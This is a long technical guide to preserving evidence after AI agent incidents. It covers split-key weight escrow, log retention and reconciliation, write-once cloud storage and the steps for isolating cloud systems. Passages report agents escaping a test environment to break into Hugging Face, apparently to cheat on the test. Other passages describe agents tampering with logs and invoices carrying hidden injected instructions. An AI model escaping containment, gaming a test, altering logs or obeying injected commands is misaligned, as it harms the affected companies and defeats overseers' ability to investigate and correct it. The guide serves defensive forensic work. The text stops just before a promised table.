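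Splitting the key prevents any one person from opening the archive. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of three people one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key where it crosses the axis. One person alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any number. Real systems use enormous numbers, and can require more than two people by using a curve instead of a line. If any three of five shares open the archive and the developer's staff hold two, the staff can't open it alone. The other three holders can still open it if the developer loses both of its shares.

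A split key protects the weights only while they are in storage. To test the model, somebody has to decrypt the weights and load them onto a machine. In a controlled re-run, that machine has no internet connection and only simulated tools. This isolation has to work in practice, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 started from a test environment. Investigators submit tests and receive the results, but never the weights. The operator logs every request and erases the working copy afterwards. With secure hardware, the operator could also prove to a regulator that it tested the archived model and not a safer substitute.

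These arrangements are expensive to maintain for decades, so the developer should set a date to review with the outside key holders whether anyone still needs the weights. If they decide to destroy the weights, they should keep the signed manifest. It is no help in rebuilding the model, and its hashes will show where a stolen copy came from if one ever turns up.

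## Preserving logs and transcripts

Investigators can use the saved weights to test what the agent might do with an invoice, but they need its logs and transcripts to find out what it did with the real ones. These records are usually deleted much sooner than the weights and often leave out important parts of a run.

### What a useful record contains

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component by default, not only the model's. For the bill-paying agent, that includes the document search, the payment program and any filters. Each entry needs a time, an anonymised user and session identifier, and an identifier for the model or component involved. The paper also recommends recording the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also recommends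 recording whether a person approved each tool call and which documents the access rules blocked.

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the traces left by OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. They gave it a series of tasks, copied the disk after each one, and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. The session transcripts were the richest source, with messages, reasoning and tool calls in one file. Other parts of the record were harder to recover.

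| Part of the record | What it could settle in the payments case | What Gruber and Hilgert found in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Full text the model received | Whether an invoice contained hidden instructions | Not stored permanently |
| Reasoning | Which rule or document the agent relied on | Often only a summary, depending on the model's provider |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent ordered, and what the payment program replied | Present, with an identifier linking each call to its result |
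| Available tools and permissions | Whether the agent could pay a new supplier without approval | No explicit record, though short-lived logs sometimes list the tools |
| Memory files | Whether an old note marked the supplier as approved | Partly recoverable from the agent's own edits, but not if a person changed the file directly |

A model's written reasoning can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Ezell and colleagues note that public accounts of the Copilot leak don't establish whether the model mistook the attacker's hidden commands for a user's request or recognised them and obeyed anyway. But reasoning is weaker evidence than a tool call, because models often leave out factors that influenced their answers.

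Even a complete transcript can mislead an investigator. When OpenClaw hands part of a task to a second agent, the second agent's transcript labels the instruction as a user message, although no person wrote it. An investigator who missed this could blame a customer for the first agent's instruction. Gruber and Hilgert also found that a request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a notes file, so a missing job doesn't prove that nobody asked for a reminder.

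The tests covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and a hosted agent may leave quite different traces. A developer that runs its own model can save the full reasoning and the assembled text, but only if it starts before the incident.

### How quickly the logs expire

In the payments case, the 30-day request logs lose one more day for every day without a legal hold. Since the wrongdoing began on day 1, the number of days lost is:

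days lost = day of the legal hold − retention period

A result below zero means nothing is lost, and the loss can't exceed the 45 days of wrongdoing. The table shows how much a longer retention period would have helped.

| Day of the legal hold | 30-day logs | 60-day logs | 90-day logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (discovery) | Days 1–15 lost | Nothing lost | Nothing lost |
| 48 | Days 1–18 lost | Nothing lost | Nothing lost |
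| 60 | Days 1–30 lost | Nothing lost | Nothing lost |
| 75 | All 45 days lost | Days 1–15 lost | Nothing lost |

With 60-day logs, the developer could take two weeks to decide and lose nothing.

A developer can't rely on outsiders to ask for records to be preserved before they are deleted. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported on 4 August 2026 that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all records of the breach. A developer that kept logs for 30 days and took no action until that day would have had records from 6 July onwards. Those would cover the main period of the incident, 7 to 13 July, but not the network scanning on 27 June. OpenAI traces the behaviour behind the breach to May, so even 60-day logs would have missed its beginning.

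Timers keep running inside a bagged phone. Log expiry is more like the routine deletion of old records, which is gradual and permanent, than like the iPhone's restart, which locks the data all at once but deletes nothing.

Cutting an agent off from the network doesn't stop its logs from expiring either, because a separate storage service usually deletes them. But the developer, unlike a phone examiner, can turn off automatic deletion in its own settings.

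Some deletion jobs run when a program starts. OpenClaw deletes runtime log files more than 24 hours old, but only when its logger starts or somebody changes the logger's settings. An assistant that has run continuously for a week may therefore still have a week of logs, and restarting it would delete most of them. Setting the logger to record more detail, an obvious step after an incident, could have the same effect. Responders should copy the log files before restarting the assistant or changing the logger's settings.

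### Exporting the logs

Four steps take the logs from a live system to a protected copy.

1. **Suspend deletion.** The on-call engineer pauses every job that removes the agent's records, including backup expiry and the clean-up rules of any outside monitoring service. After the next scheduled run, somebody checks that the oldest entry is still there.
2. **Export and hash.** Shah, the security engineer, exports the original entries with their identifiers and times, since a dashboard may show only a summary. Shah counts the entries and hashes each file immediately. The export should include files that the software has only hidden. OpenClaw, for example, renames a deleted transcript and removes it from an index, but leaves it on the disk.
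3. **Move the copy to write-once storage.** The storage should belong to an account that the agent's engineers can't administer. Shah then downloads the files again and compares the hashes.
4. **Record the gaps.** For each source, Shah writes down the first and last entry, any period without entries, and the reason if anyone knows it.

The hold should cover the payments agent and the systems it used. If the company also runs a chat assistant unconnected to the payments, preserving that assistant's logs would expose more people's conversations without helping the investigation.

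The fourth step is easy to skip, but skipping it causes trouble later. If the logs for days 1 to 15 are missing without explanation, a regulator may suspect that somebody removed them. The deletion job's log can show that they expired on schedule. Staeves and colleagues mention deletion logs and backup expiry records as evidence that remains when companies retire systems. Shah should export these too.

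Recording which transcripts are missing can also help investigators obtain them later. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) investigated the July 2026 incident with Redwood Research, and they noted limits to the completeness of their transcripts. OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and provided a more comprehensive set.

### Locks that an administrator can override

Cloud providers offer write-once storage in two strengths, which AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* calls governance mode and compliance mode. In governance mode, an administrator with a special permission can still delete a locked file or shorten its lock. In compliance mode nobody can, not even the account's root user, who normally has full control. Similarly, in Microsoft's Azure cloud, administrators can shorten or remove an "unlocked" policy but can only extend a "locked" one.

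| | Lock that an administrator can override | Lock that nobody can override |
|---|---|---|
| AWS name | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
| Azure name | Unlocked policy | Locked policy |
| Main danger | Somebody deletes evidence, by mistake or on purpose | Somebody locks the wrong files, or locks them for too long |
| Cost of a mistake | The evidence may be gone for good | The developer has to store the files until the lock expires |

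The weaker lock mainly protects the evidence from people without the special permission to override it. An administrator with that permission can delete a locked file in the AWS web console, because the console sends the override instruction by default.

With the stronger lock, a typing error can be hard to undo. If Shah enters 3,650 days instead of 365, the developer has to keep its customers' bank details for ten years. Azure accepts retention periods of up to 400 years. On AWS, the only way to delete the data early is to delete the whole account and everything else in it. Microsoft advises customers to test a policy before locking it, but not to leave it unlocked for much longer than a day.

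Because a lock can be extended but never shortened, it makes sense to start with a short one. Shah could set the stronger lock for 90 days and extend it while the case is open. Azure allows at most five extensions of a locked policy on a whole storage container, so 90-day steps would cover at most 540 days. Policies on individual file versions have no such limit.

Both providers also offer a storage setting called a legal hold, which has no end date. It protects a file even if somebody forgets to extend its lock, but anyone with the right permission can remove the hold, leaving the file unprotected unless a lock is still running. AWS's newer "event hold" seems better suited to an investigation of unknown length, because it protects a file while the hold is on and for a set time after somebody releases it. If that time were 90 days in compliance mode, investigators would have 90 days to notice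 a wrongful release.

Anyone who can delete an AWS account can get around AWS's strongest lock, so that power should belong to the legal department or an outside custodian. Someone also has to keep paying the bill, because Microsoft applies its ordinary data retention terms to an unpaid account even if a retention policy is active.

A few technical details can cause confusion:

- A lock protects one version of a file. Someone can still upload a new version under the same name, so the custody record should include the version number as well as the hash.
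- On AWS, an ordinary delete request appears to succeed, but it only puts a marker on top of the locked version. Investigators can recover a file that seems to have vanished.
- Some programs create a log file and keep adding to it. On Azure this can fail once the file has a lock, so Shah should lock an exported copy and leave the live log alone.

### Checking the log against a second source

If the agent sends an order for £4,000 but its software logs £400, a hash, a hash chain or even the strongest lock will only preserve the false entry.

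The error may be an ordinary bug, or the software may have logged the order before another program changed it. An agent that can write to its own logs could also alter them, and Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents in the July 2026 incident tried to tamper with logs. Investigators therefore need a second record from a source that the agent couldn't change.

OpenClaw records tool calls in both its runtime logs and its transcripts. Gruber and Hilgert suggest that a call in the logs but not in the transcript may be a sign of tampering. Comparing the two is worthwhile, but both files are on the same machine, where the assistant can run commands, so an agent or intruder with enough access might change both.

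Records outside the agent's reach are stronger evidence, though each covers only part of what happened.

| Second source | What it can confirm | What it usually can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Network records | That the agent's machine contacted the bank, and when | The content, if the connection was encrypted |
| Usage and billing records | How much the agent used the model | What the agent read or wrote |
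| Payment program's log | The order that arrived, and the result of the permission check | Why the agent sent it |
| Bank's records | How much money moved, when and to whom | Whether the agent or somebody using its password gave the order |

Investigators can use billing records to detect missing transcripts. OpenClaw's transcripts record how many tokens each reply used. If a month's transcripts add up to 9.2 million tokens and the model provider billed the user for 10 million, 8% of the use has no transcript. Investigators would then know to look for the missing runs, which may be harmless.

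The second source has to be independent. A dashboard that copies its figures from the agent's log will always match the log, so it adds no evidence. The payment program's log is more useful, but if the agent's engineers also administer it, the bank's records are better.

To reconcile the two sources, Shah corrects for any difference between their clocks, then matches the entries by order number. If an entry has no number, Shah looks for one in the other source with the same amount and recipient within a few minutes. For one customer's account, the agent's log for days 16 to 45 might list 212 payment orders, while the bank lists 214 payments.

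| Result of the comparison | Number | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Both records agree | 208 | Nothing to explain |
| Same order number, different amount | 1 | The log is wrong, or a program changed the order on the way |
| Only in the agent's log | 3 | The bank refused the order, or the agent's software logged a payment that it never sent |
| Only in the bank's records | 5 | Log entries are missing, or a person used the same account |

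The totals differ by only two, but nine payments need an explanation. Checking the totals alone would have hidden most of the problem.

The bank's record is better evidence of how much money left the account, and the agent's transcript is better evidence of what the agent tried to do. For the payment with two different amounts, the payment program's log can show whether the figure changed before or after the order reached it. Shah should write down which record to trust on each point, and why, but keep both originals unchanged, because correcting the log to match the bank's record would destroy the evidence of the fault.

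Of the two sets of records, only the bank's survive for days 1 to 15. They can show the first unauthorised payment and its recipient, but not the text the agent had read. The customer may still have the original invoice, which is worth asking for.

### How long to keep everything

The simplest way to avoid losing logs when they expire is to keep them longer. The main objection is privacy, since customers' transcripts are exposed to theft, misuse by staff and legal demands for as long as they exist.

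Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend a similar arrangement, with a default period that developers can extend if an incident needs investigation. This protects most users well, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem in time, which nobody did in the payments case. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default, in which case an investigation would depend on what the customer had kept.

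Developers can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the record for different lengths of time. The cheapest option is to keep full logs briefly and keep metadata for longer, including the time, model version, tools used, amount paid and document identifiers. At two kilobytes per run, a year of metadata for 20,000 invoices a day takes up less than 15 gigabytes. Investigators could use it to find out when the unauthorised payments began and whether they followed a model update, but not whether an invoice contained hidden instructions. Metadata can also be sensitive, since a list of payments can reveal a customer's suppliers and financial difficulties.

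The Isle of Man centre suggests storing a hash of a sensitive prompt alongside its metadata. If the customer later produces the invoice, investigators can check whether it is the one the agent received, but the hash is almost useless if nobody has kept the invoice. The developer should hash each document separately, because a single hash of the whole assembled text would match only if investigators could recover every part of it exactly.

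The centre also suggests masking personal details. This works for names and addresses, but in the payments case the bank account number may be the most important evidence. The developer could replace each account number with its own code, used every time that number appears. Investigators could then see that several invoices directed money to the same account without learning which account it was.

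A developer can preserve more with encrypted escrow, by encrypting each day's full logs and giving the decryption key to an outside holder who releases it only for a declared incident. The logging server needs only a public key to encrypt the logs, so an intruder there can't read earlier days' logs. When the retention period ends, the key holder destroys that day's key, which makes the logs unreadable even if a mistyped retention lock keeps the files for ten years. A legal hold must cover the keys as well as the files. Escrow is still a form of retention, and users have to trust the key holder to refuse casual requests and destroy the keys on time.

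Sampling keeps complete transcripts of a small random share of runs. If the agent made 40 unauthorised payments in the first 15 days, a 1% sample would have a 33% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample an 87% chance. But the chance of including the first payment would be only 1% or 5%. Random samples are therefore useful for estimating how often something goes wrong, but are unlikely to include the transcript needed to explain a particular event.

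It is better to set retention periods by risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when agents help with financial decisions or have access to users' accounts. For the bill-paying agent, it would be reasonable to keep readable logs for 30 days, metadata for a year, and encrypted transcripts of every run that moved money, also for a year. Investigators on day 45 could then open the transcript of the first unauthorised payment. The case for keeping a year of transcripts is much weaker for a chat assistant that can't act outside the conversation, particularly if people use it to ask about their health.

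## Isolating a cloud-hosted system, and where the comparison with a Faraday bag fails

A longer retention period protects the payments agent's transcripts from routine expiry, but anyone with the right account can still delete them or shorten the period again. Police protect a phone from a similar threat by putting it in a Faraday bag. The nearest equivalent for a developer is to cut the system off from the network, which may stop the agent from doing more harm but does little to protect the evidence.

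### Four conditions that make the bag work

A Faraday bag is useful because of four facts about a seized phone that officers can usually take for granted.

| Condition | A seized phone | The bill-paying agent in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is one object in one place | Mostly true | False: it is spread over many rented machines and several storage services |
| Harmful commands arrive by radio | True of a remote wipe, though not of timers | False: they go to the cloud provider, which carries them out |
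| Blocking the commands leaves the contents alone | Mostly true, if the phone has power | Often false: isolation can cause the provider's software to delete a machine |
| The holder is not the suspect | True | False: the developer holds the evidence and may be at fault |

A rented machine is usually a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer and shares a physical one with others. Its disk may be on different hardware. NIST studied the resulting problems in its 2020 report IR 8006. According to Knowt's study notes on that report, *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Science Challenges NIST.IR.8006*, investigators may find only traces of a virtual machine because its data can be on drives in several countries. A follow-up to the report, *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture* (Herman, Iorga and colleagues, 2024), sorts 62 such challenges into nine categories,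 including data collection, law and training.

The second condition fails because of the control plane, the part of a cloud service through which customers create, change and delete machines, storage, keys and permissions. To delete a disk, an engineer sends the cloud provider a signed request, which never passes through the machine that uses the disk. The provider's software checks that the engineer's account has permission, then deletes the disk.

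Suppose Shah, the security engineer, blocks all network traffic to one of the agent's machines at 13:05. At 13:06 a clean-up program sends the provider a request to delete the machine's disk, and the provider deletes it. The block doesn't prevent this because the request goes to the provider, not to the machine. A phone in a Faraday bag would be in the same position if its manufacturer could erase it without sending it a signal.

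Isolation can even trigger the deletion. The hard drive that would destroy itself after losing its mobile signal was an expensive curiosity in 2014, but ordinary cloud systems can delete a machine that loses its network connection. Many of them send each machine a regular test request, called a health check. An isolated machine can't answer, so the auto-scaling service, which adds and removes machines to match demand, terminates it as faulty and starts a new one. The security company Alert Logic therefore tells AWS customers to detach a machine from this service before they quarantine it.

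The last condition is that the people preserving the evidence can be trusted with it. Police officers rarely have anything to lose from what is on a suspect's phone, but the developer's engineers may have written the weak permission check that let the payments through, and they also administer the logs that would show it.

### What takes the place of a remote wipe

At least five kinds of event can destroy evidence in the cloud without any break-in.

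| Event | Example in the payments case | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete command from a valid account | An engineer who wants to save money deletes old disks | Withdrawing the right to delete, or write-once storage |
| Destruction of an encryption key | Somebody retires the key that protects the document store | Blocking key deletion, and keeping a copy under another key |
| Expiry rule | The storage service deletes logs after 30 days | Suspending the rule |
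| Automatic replacement of machines | Demand falls in the evening, and the auto-scaling service returns ten machines | Detaching the machines from that service |
| Provider's update | The company that supplies a model replaces it with a newer version | Only that company can stop it |

Destroying an encryption key is the least visible of these. Cloud storage usually encrypts files, and if somebody destroys the only copy of the key, two terabytes of files can remain in storage, intact but permanently unreadable. If Shah computed the hashes from the encrypted files, they will still match, so an integrity check won't reveal the problem. The large cloud providers normally wait some days before they destroy a key for good, so the developer can cancel the request if somebody notices it in time.

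A delete command is dangerous because the provider has no reason to question it. Herman and colleagues give the example of an attacker who deletes logs to hide their activity, and suggest a tool that checks log files against digitally signed summaries. The tool would show that a log was missing but couldn't restore it, so the developer would still need a copy that the attacker's account can't reach.

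The last row matters most to companies that build their agents on another company's model, because they can isolate all their own machines and still lose the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that there is no standard procedure for asking a supplier to disclose evidence.

Cutting the network doesn't stop any of these events, because they happen in the provider's systems. It does block commands the agent sends from the isolated machine. That is worth doing if the agent has permission to delete things, but a copy of its credentials will still work from anywhere else.

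### The order of work in the cloud

To protect a cloud system, responders have to start with the accounts and keys, and turn to the machines afterwards.

1. Restrict the accounts that can delete. Save the existing permissions, then withdraw deletion rights from every person, program and agent that can do without them for a few hours. Suspend expiry rules at the same time.
2. Protect the encryption keys by blocking requests to delete or disable them.
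3. Copy the control-plane logs to a separate evidence account.
4. Take the affected machines out of service without terminating them.
5. Capture memory where possible.
6. Take snapshots of disks and databases. A snapshot is a copy of a disk, database or memory as it stood at one moment.
7. Revoke the remaining access and isolate the machines from the network.

The first step should leave one or two people with full rights so that someone can undo a mistake. They shouldn't be the engineers who run the agent.

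#### The log of the control plane

A control-plane log records who asked the cloud provider to do what, and when. By default, AWS keeps a 90-day log of management actions, such as starting a machine or changing a permission. Customers who want a longer record, or a record of what happens to individual files, have to set it up themselves. On default settings, the log would show that somebody had deleted an entire disk but not that somebody had deleted one log file from a storage folder, and the developer couldn't add that detail later.

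#### The evidence account

An evidence account is a separate account with the cloud provider that the agent's engineers cannot access. AWS's *Cyber forensics* recommends one even if the same people do security and forensic work, because the separation helps keep their continuing analysis of the event from contaminating the evidence. The provider also logs what responders do in the account. If somebody later accuses Shah of tampering, the log can show which account made each copy, when, and in what steps.

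The account has to exist before the incident because new ones take time to set up, according to AWS. Google Cloud describes a similar arrangement, with examination tools already installed and tested. Neither arrangement guarantees that a court will accept the results. AWS says it makes no such claim and tells customers to get legal advice.

Encrypted snapshots need extra preparation. If Shah copies one to the evidence account and the copy still depends on the original key, anyone who destroys that key makes the copy unreadable. AWS advises giving forensic staff permission to decrypt the data in the original account and re-encrypt it with a key that belongs to the evidence account. It recommends granting this permission on every relevant key before an incident, because changing a key's rules during one can disrupt programs that use the key and delay the response.

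The evidence account then has its own copies and keys. It is a much better counterpart to a Faraday bag than a blocked network is, because a delete command from the developer's ordinary accounts can't reach it.

#### Taking machines out of service

Customers can usually stop a cloud machine or terminate it. Stopping the machine is like switching off a computer, and it keeps the machine's ordinary disks. Terminating it returns the machine to the provider and may delete those disks.

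AWS tells responders to record the machine's ID, type, network address, region, software image and launch time before they touch it. They should then turn on termination protection, change any setting that would terminate the machine at shutdown, and make sure its disks will survive if it is terminated anyway. Termination protection mainly blocks direct commands to terminate the machine, so responders should also detach it from the auto-scaling service, which could still terminate it.

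AWS places that detachment after the memory capture, but doing it earlier seems better for a machine that serves a model. While the machine is in service, it keeps receiving requests from other customers, and each request can overwrite traces of the payment that Shah wants to examine. Detaching the machine also removes the risk that it will be deleted halfway through the work when demand falls in the evening.

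#### Memory, and whether to isolate first

Disk snapshots don't include what a machine holds only in memory, so responders have to copy the memory with a separate tool. AWS's incident response guide says it is essential to do this before isolating the machine. But an automated workflow on AWS's security blog isolates the machine first and copies the memory afterwards, and Google Cloud's instructions for live examination also put isolation first.

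Isolating the machine before copying its memory breaks its connections to other computers, and a list of open connections may show what the agent was doing. Isolation might also set off a "deadman switch" of the kind that Brezinski and Killalea describe. But an agent that is attacking another company can do a lot of damage in the 20 minutes it takes to copy a large memory. The sensible rule is to copy first if responders have already removed the agent's means of doing harm, and otherwise to isolate first and leave the power on.

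Isolation may also be less complete than it looks. On AWS, changing a machine's firewall rules blocks new connections but leaves some existing ones open, so an agent already connected to an outside computer could keep using that connection. AWS suggests adding a second kind of network rule to interrupt it.

#### Snapshots of disks and databases

Snapshots are one of the cloud's advantages. Copying a physical disk requires obtaining it and reading all of it, whereas Google Cloud describes remote snapshots as almost instantaneous. SANS, a security training institute, notes that investigators can take them while the machine is running. AWS puts the disk snapshot before the memory capture. This departs from the usual practice of capturing the most volatile evidence first, but it preserves the disk before a memory tool can write to it. If the snapshot takes only seconds to start, starting it first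 barely delays the memory capture.

Snapshots are also less complete than the bit-for-bit images that examiners make from a physical drive. SANS warns that a full disk image isn't possible on Google Cloud because of how it handles unallocated space, the part of a disk where remnants of deleted files often survive. This is a serious loss if somebody has deleted evidence. Carey and Reemelin (2016) reported that NIST's working group ranked the recovery of deleted cloud data among its most urgent problems.

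Some machines also have temporary disks inside the physical computer, which AWS's ordinary snapshots don't cover. Machines for AI work often have large ones, and software may keep logs on them. These disks lose their contents when the machine stops, so Shah has to copy the files while it is still running.

AWS lists three ways to preserve a database: copy the machine that runs it, take a snapshot of the whole database, or export only the relevant records. A full snapshot is safer on the first day, when nobody yet knows which records are relevant. Examiners then work on a read-only copy, as they would with a physical disk.

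#### Revoking what is left

In the final step, responders take away the agent's remaining credentials. AWS issues long-term credentials called access keys, which are not encryption keys. It is better at first to deactivate an access key than to delete it, because responders can reactivate it later but can't recover a deleted one. This is especially useful because every program that uses the key will stop working. Responders have to revoke temporary credentials separately.

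Responders revoke the agent's remaining rights last because doing so can make programs crash or restart while responders are still copying their memory. By then, they have already revoked the dangerous rights to pay and to delete. If the agent has other ways to cause serious harm, responders should revoke those at the start too.

### The procedure in the payments case

Suppose the bill-paying agent runs on 40 machines. The surviving logs show that six of them have handled an unauthorised payment since they last started. By 13:15 on day 45, the on-call engineer has withdrawn the agent's permission to pay and suspended deletion and updates.

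Shah starts with the control-plane log. The request logs for days 1 to 15 are gone, but the control-plane log is kept for 90 days by default, so it still covers the whole period and the six weeks before it. It can show whether anyone changed the permissions of the agent's cloud account just before the first unauthorised payment, or started machines with a new version of the software. If it shows neither, those explanations become less likely. The log doesn't record what the invoices contained or any changes somebody made inside the payment program.

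Shah then detaches the six machines, and the auto-scaling service starts replacements so that the agent can continue its other work. If each machine has a terabyte of memory and the tool copies one gigabyte per second, each copy takes about 17 minutes. The six copies can run at once and take up six terabytes in the evidence account. A developer who wants to automate the copying has to plan for this delay, because AWS's short automation programs stop after 15 minutes. AWS recommends splitting a longer collection into a series of steps.

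The disk snapshots start just before the memory copies. Snapshots of the document store and the payment program's database follow, and Shah records the time of each. A false entry that an editor corrects at 13:40 would appear in a 13:30 snapshot but not in one from 13:50, so snapshots from different times may differ without any tampering. The request logs are exported next, at 14:10.

Keeping the six machines running would cost $14,400 a day at a rent of $100 an hour each. AWS recommends shutting a machine down once responders have acquired the available evidence. Shah can stop the machines that afternoon, after checking the copies and moving the data off the temporary disks, but should not terminate them until the investigators agree that nothing else on them is needed.

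A bagged phone stays a single item of evidence, but after three hours Shah has six memory copies, at least six disk snapshots, two or more database snapshots and a set of logs, each with its own hash and entry in the custody record. An automated procedure that writes these entries as it makes the copies would be more reliable than a tired engineer typing them into a spreadsheet.

### When to stop the system at once

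Containing an agent conflicts with preserving evidence because the quickest way to stop the agent often destroys the most evidence. Responders have several options between doing nothing and shutting everything down.

| Action | What it stops | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw one permission | One kind of harmful action | Very little, if somebody saves the old settings |
| Detach a machine from service | New requests to that machine | Little, though work in progress may fail |
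| Isolate a machine from the network | Contact with other systems, once responders cut existing connections too | The open connections |
| Stop a machine | Everything on that machine | Its memory and temporary disks |
| Terminate or rebuild a machine | Everything on that machine, including hidden programs | Often its ordinary disks as well |

AWS repeats NIST's criteria for choosing among such measures. They include the possible damage, the need for evidence, the effect on customers, the time and staff required, and how complete and lasting the solution would be. NIST doesn't rank them, but for an AI agent the possible damage should usually come first.

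Stopping the machines at once is right if the harm is serious and continuing, and nobody can quickly remove the agent's means of causing it. For example, the agent may be breaking into a hospital's network or sending a dangerous model's weights to an unknown computer. Responders will lose the contents of memory, including the agent's current work and perhaps any credentials it has stolen. They can still save the ordinary disks, the stored transcripts and the control-plane log if they stop the machines rather than terminate them.

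The payments agent doesn't meet the test. If it makes three unauthorised payments of £4,000 a day, a 17-minute delay costs about £140 on average, or nothing if someone first withdraws the agent's permission to pay. The harm is also limited to money, which the developer can repay.

Rebuilding is the hardest case. After an intrusion, engineers may not trust a machine until they have erased it and reinstalled everything. OpenAI rebuilt computing clusters after the July 2026 incident. A rebuild can be justified for security, but it should wait for snapshots unless the delay is dangerous.

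Much of the conflict between preserving evidence and stopping harm comes from poor preparation. If responders can stop an agent from paying suppliers only by switching off its machines, they have to choose between saving the evidence in memory and protecting customers' money. They rarely face that choice if the developer has given the payment tool its own permission, which an engineer can withdraw with one command. Recording transcripts continuously also helps, because much less of the evidence then exists only in memory.

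A developer could shorten the remaining delay by having a serious alert start the snapshots and memory copies automatically. AWS warns that a fully automatic response to a false alarm could interrupt legitimate business, and suggests that a person approve the collection or the quarantine. Disk snapshots can start automatically because they seldom disturb anyone, but quarantine affects customers, so a person should approve it if there is time.

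Preparation also has to cover machines that are deleted before anyone raises an alarm. When a system routinely replaces its machines, AWS suggests collecting evidence from each one before its automatic deletion, and doing so only for important systems or sensitive data to save space. The developer in the payments case could save the disk of every retired machine that had sent a payment order, but with machines replaced that often, it would probably be cheaper to send the logs to central storage as the agent writes them and save disks only after an alert.

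### Shared machines and other people's data

A cloud provider may run several customers' virtual machines on one physical computer. No developer can seize that computer, and even a court would hesitate to order it, because the computer also holds other customers' data. Collecting one customer's data without exposing another's is an unsolved problem, according to Herman and colleagues. The provider also controls the hypervisor, the software that divides the computer into virtual machines. The hypervisor's logs might show whether one virtual machine interfered with another, but their use is poorly understood, according to Knowt's notes on IR 8006.

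A developer that runs a very large model often rents whole machines, so it may not share them with other tenants. But the model processes requests from several of the developer's customers together, so a copy of one machine's memory can still contain conversations unrelated to the payments. Shah can't remove them without altering the copy. The practical answer is to encrypt the original copy, restrict who can open it, and give examiners an extract that covers only the relevant requests.

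### Evidence in several countries

If the agent's machines are in Ireland and the United States, the law may not allow the developer to copy everything to one place, even if it could do so in minutes. AWS recommends keeping evidence in the region where responders collected it, to avoid problems with rules about where data may be stored, and gives the option of one evidence account for each region. Shah would then hold two sets of copies and move only what the lawyers had cleared.

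Outside investigators have a harder time because they may need a court order for data without knowing where it is physically stored. Herman and colleagues also note a lack of effective channels for cooperation between countries. An AI case can involve more countries than most. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the training, the hosting, the use and the parties may each be in a different one. The technical steps should therefore not wait until jurisdiction is settled. A snapshot kept in the same region as the system preserves the evidence while lawyers work out who may examine it.

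### When the evidence belongs to somebody else

How much evidence a company can preserve depends on the kind of cloud service it rents. According to Knowt's notes, IR 8006 makes the general point that customers have the most control when they rent machines and the least when they use finished software.

| What the company rents | What it can preserve itself | What it has to ask for |
|---|---|---|
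| Machines, on which it runs its own model | Disks, memory, weights, logs and control-plane records | Hypervisor and hardware records |
| Access to another company's model | Its own instructions, documents, tool records, and the text it sent and received | Weights, internal logs and the exact model version |
| A finished AI product | Its own inputs, the replies and any exports the product offers | Almost everything else |

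A customer of the bill-paying agent falls in the last row of the table. It can save the invoices, replies and dates, and write to the developer the same day to ask for the rest.

Such a request may produce little. Nextgov's *NIST Calls for Standards to Improve Forensic Capabilities in the Cloud* (2020) quotes IR 8006 on why outsiders struggle to learn which records a cloud provider keeps. The provider's representatives may not know the technology or the records well, and the report adds that "companies benefit from not keeping such records". Martin Herman, who worked on the report, told Nextgov that providers with better records might have to use staff time and computing power to find and process them for investigators.

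The incentive is real, although it may be weaker for an AI developer that needs detailed records to repair its own product. Customers can address it before they sign a service contract, which NIST warns may not require the provider to keep or hand over evidence within a set time. A useful clause for the payments agent would name the records, set a minimum retention period, and require the developer to suspend deletion within, say, four hours of a written request. It should also require the developer to give notice before withdrawing a model version.

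A customer should also ask in advance whether the developer saves the full text that the model receives, because text that nobody saved can't be recovered under any contract.

### Where the comparison holds

The comparison with a phone works well if the model runs on a device that investigators can pick up. A laptop with a downloaded model may hold the weights, the chat history and the settings on one disk. If police seize it, all four conditions hold. A shielded enclosure can block both a remote wipe and an update that would replace the model. If the laptop is already on, officers should keep it powered, because its memory may contain the current conversation and the keys to the encrypted disk.

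The same is true of a model that runs on a phone, with the limits that apply to any bagged phone. The inactivity timer will still restart the phone, and the assistant's history may still expire. Examiners also have to find out where the model runs. If the assistant's app sends every question to a cloud service, the bag protects only the records on the phone, and the developer may still delete those in the cloud.

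Robots are harder to isolate. Much of the evidence may be inside one machine, including sensor recordings and the model that controlled its movements, and the owner or maker may be able to alter that evidence by radio. A large robot won't fit into a bag, so investigators would need to use a shielded room or disable each radio. But a robot can keep moving without a network, and some are programmed to react when they lose contact, such as by returning to a base. Responders should therefore prevent the robot from moving before they block its signals, preferably without cutting power to its computer. They should then copy the data quickly, because many recording systems overwrite their oldest footage when the storage is full.

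A developer can isolate its own servers almost as well as a phone in a Faraday bag if they are in one building and don't depend on an outside control plane. Unplugging the network cables then stops delete commands from outside. Responders also have to disconnect the second network connection that many servers have for administrators, because somebody can use it to restart or erase a machine even if the main connection is unplugged. Scheduled clean-up jobs on the servers will keep running, like the timers in a phone.

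Even then, the developer holds the evidence about its own conduct. Disconnecting the servers keeps out outsiders, but not an employee who can walk into the room. For a serious incident, the developer could ask an outside examiner to watch the copying, take away one set of sealed copies and keep the hashes.

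## How evidence was handled in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence ended up at both companies, and on machines and accounts that belonged to neither.

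The table lists OpenAI's main decisions about its share of the evidence.

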